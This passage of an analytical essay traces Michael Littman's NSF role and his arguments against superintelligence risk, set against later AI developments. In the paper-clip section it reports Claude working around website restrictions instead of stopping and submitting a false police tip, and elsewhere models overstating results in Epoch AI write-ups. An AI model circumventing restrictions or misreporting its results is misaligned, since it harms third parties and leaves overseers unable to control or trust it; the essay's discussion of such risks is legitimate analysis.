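Littman also influenced AI safety research outside NSF. On his first day at NSF, he learned that he co-chaired the government's interagency working group on AI research and had to write its national plan. He told Baek (2025), in *Man + Machine*, that his reaction was "What? Now?" The other co-chairs came from the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Martonosi co-chaired the subcommittee above them.

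The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) kept eight strategies from the 2016 and 2019 plans and added a ninth, on international cooperation. The plan was meant to coordinate agencies' spending on AI research.

The fourth strategy is about safety and security. Its basic question is how much testing is enough before anyone deploys a system whose behavior is unpredictable or hard to explain. The 2023 plan called for developers to consider safety from design through to monitoring in use. It recommended research on formal verification and on "neurosymbolic programming", which combines deep learning with the automatic writing of programs. It also warned that components that are safe on their own may be unsafe together, and called for ways to test whole systems as well as their components. NSF had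 opened SLES three months earlier, so the plan can't have been the reason for the program, but the two have much in common.

The plan also has a paragraph on long-term risks. One is the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, which might arise from systems that modify themselves. Another is specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing what people wanted. The plan describes such risks as hard to quantify and in need of more research.

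At most, this shows that Littman was willing to help produce a plan that treated human extinction as worth studying, whatever doubts he had about superintelligence. It does not establish that he was worried about extinction, because he was one of 27 people, from more than a dozen agencies, who were updating an existing document.

### Littman's last months at NSF

Littman told Baek in February 2025 that his colleagues had spent "basically two years" following up President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and that it was more or less off the table now that President Trump had revoked it. Biden had signed the order in October 2023, so they had worked under it for about 15 months.

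NSF's programs lost less than this suggests. DeBlanc-Knowles and Littman had listed the agency's tasks under the order, which included starting the NAIRR pilot, setting up four new AI institutes and helping to develop test beds. NSF has continued to fund all three kinds of work under Trump. SLES did not depend on the order either. NSF opened the program before Biden signed the order, and the second-round grants described above began before Trump revoked it.

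The day-to-day disruption may have done more to hold Littman back. He had started 2025 with several priorities, but he no longer knew which were still valid because new demands came every day. He called it "nonstop whack-a-mole". A federal hiring freeze had also stopped the search for his successor just before interviews were due to begin. He feared the freeze might last indefinitely, and NSF dissolved the division before it had a new permanent director.

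When Baek's article came out in June, Littman still hoped to finish two projects before he left NSF for his new job at Brown, which he started on 1 July. One was a series of lessons on AI for NSF staff who did not work in the field. The other was an AI roadmap for the agency, which would introduce newcomers to its current AI research and future plans. It is unclear whether he finished the roadmap. Since it was partly a guide for newcomers, NSF could have used it without publishing it, but the reorganization would soon have made any description of the old divisions out of date.

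## Littman's arguments against superintelligence risk

Littman had argued against fears of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) for about a decade before he joined NSF. In a 2011 interview, *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he gave a 10 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2050, 50 percent by 2062 and 90 percent by 2112. He put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity at "epsilon", a mathematician's term for a number close to zero, and was more afraid of high-energy physics experiments.

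Littman also gave "epsilon" as the chance that a human-level system would raise itself to massive superhuman intelligence within five years. He said that intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works, and that a machine can't speed that up by thinking about itself.

### The 2015 essay

Littman made a fuller case in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*, published by Live Science in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a group worried about powerful AI, had just published an open letter on making AI beneficial, and journalists had reported it as a warning of doom. Littman called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humanity "purely science fiction".

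Littman criticized a three-stage scenario from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. First, scientists and engineers improve computers and software at an increasing pace. Then they create programs as intelligent as people, and these programs improve themselves so fast that an "intelligence explosion" follows. Finally, a single superintelligence outwits humanity. Littman agreed that computers and software were improving quickly, and he regarded the final stage as a philosophical exercise. But he objected to the intelligence explosion, which he said conflicted with what was known about computing and natural intelligence.

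Littman thought the idea came from projecting Moore's law forward, and he gave two reasons why computers could not keep getting faster. Production costs had been rising exponentially along with speed. Quantum physics also limits how quickly a transistor can work, and the technologies that might replace silicon were still speculative.

These are good reasons to expect growth in chip speed to end, but AI could still become dangerous if it got far enough ahead of people first. Littman explained why in 2025, while describing other people's worries on the Digital Disruption podcast *This Is Why Everything You Know About AI Is Wrong*. He said that humans are arguably not that much more intelligent than chimpanzees, yet the survival of chimpanzees depends on what humans decide. If a small lead is enough, a limit on chip speed is reassuring only if it keeps machines near or below the human level.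 Littman did not argue in the essay that it would.

### Hard problems and good approximations

Littman's third reason came from the theory of computation. He wrote that most computational problems people associate with human intelligence are "NP-complete". A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast method for solving any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

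Suppose a manager has to put each of 50 workers on either the day shift or the night shift while meeting a long list of conditions. There are 2^50 possible rosters, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs 13 days to check them all. A computer 1,000 times faster needs only 19 minutes. But each extra worker doubles the number of rosters, and 1,000 is roughly 2^10, so in 13 days the faster computer can handle only about 60 workers. A computer a million times faster can handle about 70. If intelligence meant solving such problems exactly by brute force, huge gains in speed would bring small gains in ability, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

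Littman's example of an NP-complete problem was factoring, which means finding the whole numbers that divide a large number. Factoring is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, and most theorists think it is not. The mistake barely affects his argument, since he could have used the roster problem instead.

More importantly, the argument omits that programmers can improve the method as well as the machine. Littman knew this. A comment under the 2011 interview, evidently by him, describes progress on 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem much like the roster one. Trying every case takes about 2^n steps, but researchers had found methods that take c^n steps, with smaller and smaller values of c. If c falls from 2 to 1.3, the number of steps once needed for 50 workers is enough for more than 130. That is a far bigger gain than a computer 1,000 times faster would bring, although the number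 of steps still grows exponentially.

The main weakness of the argument is that NP-completeness concerns methods that find an exact answer in every case, including the worst. It doesn't rule out methods that usually find a good answer. Littman wrote that people don't solve these problems exactly either: "By and large, we cheat." They build a simplified mental model of the world and accept some loss of accuracy. A machine could do the same, and it would only need better models than people's to outperform them. Littman added that no computer could accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself. Perfect simulation may well be impossible, but weather forecasters routinely make useful predictions of tomorrow's weather without it.

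### "Many breakthroughs away"

By 2017 Littman was relying on a different argument, that human-level AI was too distant to prepare for. He explained it to Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who was asking researchers about superintelligence. Kaufman posted a summary, *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), a few days later, on 9 July.

Littman thought that people would probably build human-level AI eventually, but that it was many breakthroughs away. He did not believe that neural networks and reinforcement learning could produce it without new ideas about how intelligence works. Using deep learning had made him less impressed with it. When he tried to replicate results, he often found that they depended on several settings being in just the right range.

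Littman concluded that nobody could yet do productive work on the risk from superintelligence. Researchers could make mutually consistent deductions but could not test them, so they could not tell whether they were making progress. He saw more value in research on how to specify what people want from an AI system, which he was doing himself. He thought this research was useful for existing systems but not for those far in the future, because nobody knew what they would look like.

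Kaufman raised the possibility of "prosaic AGI", human-level AI built through more engineering, without fundamentally new ideas. If that is possible, safety researchers can test their work on early versions of the systems that worry them. The idea was so far from Littman's own views that he struggled to say what would follow from it. He later told Kaufman by email that it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity and assume that more computation would produce more of it.

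In December 2020, Littman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if a deep learning network needed only enough computing power to reach superintelligence, that would be "really scary, because we won't be in the loop at all". But he expected developers to face many difficulties and to learn how to control the technology as they overcame them. He compared AI to a Boeing 747, which is built by people who understand it rather than springing into existence.

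Later events count partly against Littman. He told Digital Disruption that he had asked the person who first taught him machine learning why they had not foreseen that a system trained to predict the next word could sound intelligent. The person replied, "We just didn't believe it." They had not had enough data or computing power to find out. Developers also built chatbots without gaining the control he had expected them to gain. He told FedScoop that there was no obvious way to fix the chatbots' strange answers.

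Littman may still be right that human-level AI needs new ideas. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that the newest AI100 study found that scaling, or building ever larger systems, is reaching its limits. But even if Littman is right, safety research would not be premature, because today's systems are capable enough to cause harm and are available for testing. Littman's own NSF program paid researchers to run such tests.

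### What the 2021 AI100 panel considered dangerous

Littman chaired the AI100 panel that reported in September 2021. The panel discussed four dangers at length in *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021). One was "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can solve any social problem when it is only a tool. The others were disinformation, discrimination in medicine, and treating statistical predictions about people as certainties, especially in courts and policing.

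One of the medical examples was a program from the health company Optum that identified patients who might benefit from extra care. Its designers excluded race but had it predict each patient's future cost as a measure of how sick the patient was. Care for Black patients cost $1,800 a year less than care for other patients with the same needs, so the program underestimated how sick Black patients were. The program met a target that was not what people wanted, and many fears about superintelligence are about the same kind of failure in a much more powerful system.

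The panel mentioned that connection only briefly. It wrote that "losing meaningful control" over AI becomes more concerning as systems grow more capable and society comes to depend on them, and it noted new research on making AI less reliant on objectives that designers can easily get wrong. It then turned to what it called subtler dangers of the present.

These views came from a panel of 17 members, not just Littman, and the committee that oversees AI100 suggested the questions, according to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). Since this question was about the most *pressing* dangers, members could have left out superintelligence because they thought it was distant rather than impossible. The sentence about losing control is also poor evidence that Littman had become worried. Nine months earlier he had told Fridman that he did not find the existential threat from AI convincing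 and was "pretty confident" in that view.

AI100's leaders have since given the subject more weight than the panel did. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) made catastrophic outcomes, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems", one of ten priorities. Its four authors, who did not include Littman, were a founder of AI100 and three past, present or future chairs of its committee.

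### The paper-clip globe

When Littman arrived at NSF in July 2022, a colleague complained that Littman's office walls were bare. Littman asked DALL-E, an AI image generator, to "make a globe out of paper clips" and printed the result. Baek presented this as a small experiment on whether AI might try to destroy humanity.

The joke refers to a thought experiment by Bostrom. In Littman's retelling, a system whose goal is to maximize paper-clip production works out that people might turn it off, so it kills them. It then makes paper clips from the iron in their blood, from the rest of the Earth and probably from the neighboring part of the solar system. Bostrom's point is that a capable enough system with almost any unlimited goal would have a reason to keep itself running and gather resources, even if it didn't hate anyone.

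DALL-E has none of the features that make Bostrom's system dangerous. Littman asked for one picture, so there was nothing to maximize. DALL-E can only produce images, and it has no continuing goal that switching it off would frustrate. People would have expected a harmless picture whether or not they accept Bostrom's argument, so the picture isn't evidence for either side. Littman was having fun and presumably knew this.

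A better test needs a system that can act, and AI companies now have many such systems. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (2026) reported in October that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, a version of Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026). Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

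These incidents support one step in Bostrom's argument, that a system working on a task may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around. They are not evidence that Claude would resist being turned off or try to gain power. In Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (September 2025), Littman said that people are in charge and "programs are not in charge, they're programs." Anthropic's staff were in charge in that they could cut off the access. But the delay over the false tip shows that this control is limited, because people can't stop a program from doing something they haven't noticed.

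### Can language models come up with anything new?

In 2023 Littman told FedScoop that he had read documents in which foreign governments hoped AI would help solve the climate crisis. He said that unless somebody had already written down the solution, language models would not be able to "articulate something that we haven't already thought of".

This is now wrong as a general claim about language models. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes a clear exception in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles this problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming a space. Rotating three-dimensional space, for example, keeps every point on the axis of rotation on that axis, so the axis is called an invariant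 subspace. The question was whether every operator of a standard kind has an invariant subspace when the space has infinitely many dimensions. The paper constructs an operator that has none. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

People can do more of the thinking in other cases. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. But the counterexample alone refutes the claim that these systems can only repeat what someone has written.

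In the same interview, Littman made the narrower claim that he was "very, very skeptical" that "the systems that we have now" could find good solutions to problems people had not already discussed. The proofs of 2026 don't refute this, because he was talking about the models of 2023. They are also weak evidence about climate policy, which nobody can check the way a computer checks a proof, since its effects take decades and depend on what governments and voters do.

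### AI research done by AI

The intelligence explosion that Littman rejected in 2015 requires AI to speed up AI research. Two studies from late 2026 give different impressions of how much AI has done this so far.

METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully assess this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

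The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method was not new to them.

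The two results are compatible. METR studied a company where people and AI work together, while Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a good research idea on their own. AI can save much of the time spent on coding and experiments even if researchers still have to supply most of the ideas.

For an explosion, AI would also have to do more than double the pace of progress once. Better systems would have to keep raising the pace, and do so faster than the remaining problems got harder. METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that this process has started, but Epoch AI's test is a reason to doubt that it can continue without people yet.

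Littman's 2011 argument holds up better here than his 2015 one. He said that intelligence improves through experiments, and AI researchers do have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. But their experiments run on computers, which makes them much faster than experiments with robots or medicines, and AI systems can run many at once. The need for experiments may therefore slow an explosion in AI research less than he expected.

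### Littman's statements in 2025 and 2026

Littman has become more willing to discuss the danger, but he still thinks people exaggerate it. When Digital Disruption asked him in 2025 whether fear of an AI takeover was irrational, he said he "definitely" didn't want to call it that, and mentioned close colleagues who worked on the problem. He said a takeover was possible in principle but nothing to get "very worked up about". He had left a 2016 workshop on the subject at New York University thinking that some of the people warning of an imminent threat were knowingly exaggerating to get attention.

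Littman also said that fear makes people less creative, so even those who take the problem seriously should approach it playfully. That may be good advice for researchers, but it doesn't address how likely a catastrophe is.

He also became less certain, at least for a while, of his 2017 view that current methods could not produce human-level AI. In 2025 he said that the people who simply wanted to build bigger machines might be right, though he thought they would more likely "fall well short". He called it "stunning" how much closer the field's big breakthrough now seemed. That August, in Brown University's *Q&A with Michael Littman* (2025), he said AI was "still not showing deep insight", and that his standard answer to people's worries was "it's not as bad as you think".

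By October 2026 he sounded firmer again. He told Scallan that more examples would never cover all the decisions an animal or a person has to make to survive, and that "there has to be something else". His answer was reinforcement learning, his own field. AI companies already use it to train models on tasks where they can check the results, such as mathematics, so they may mainly need a way to get the same feedback in the physical world, rather than a new idea. The interview came out a week before METR published its assessment of Anthropic and about a month before Claude's paper on invariant subspaces.
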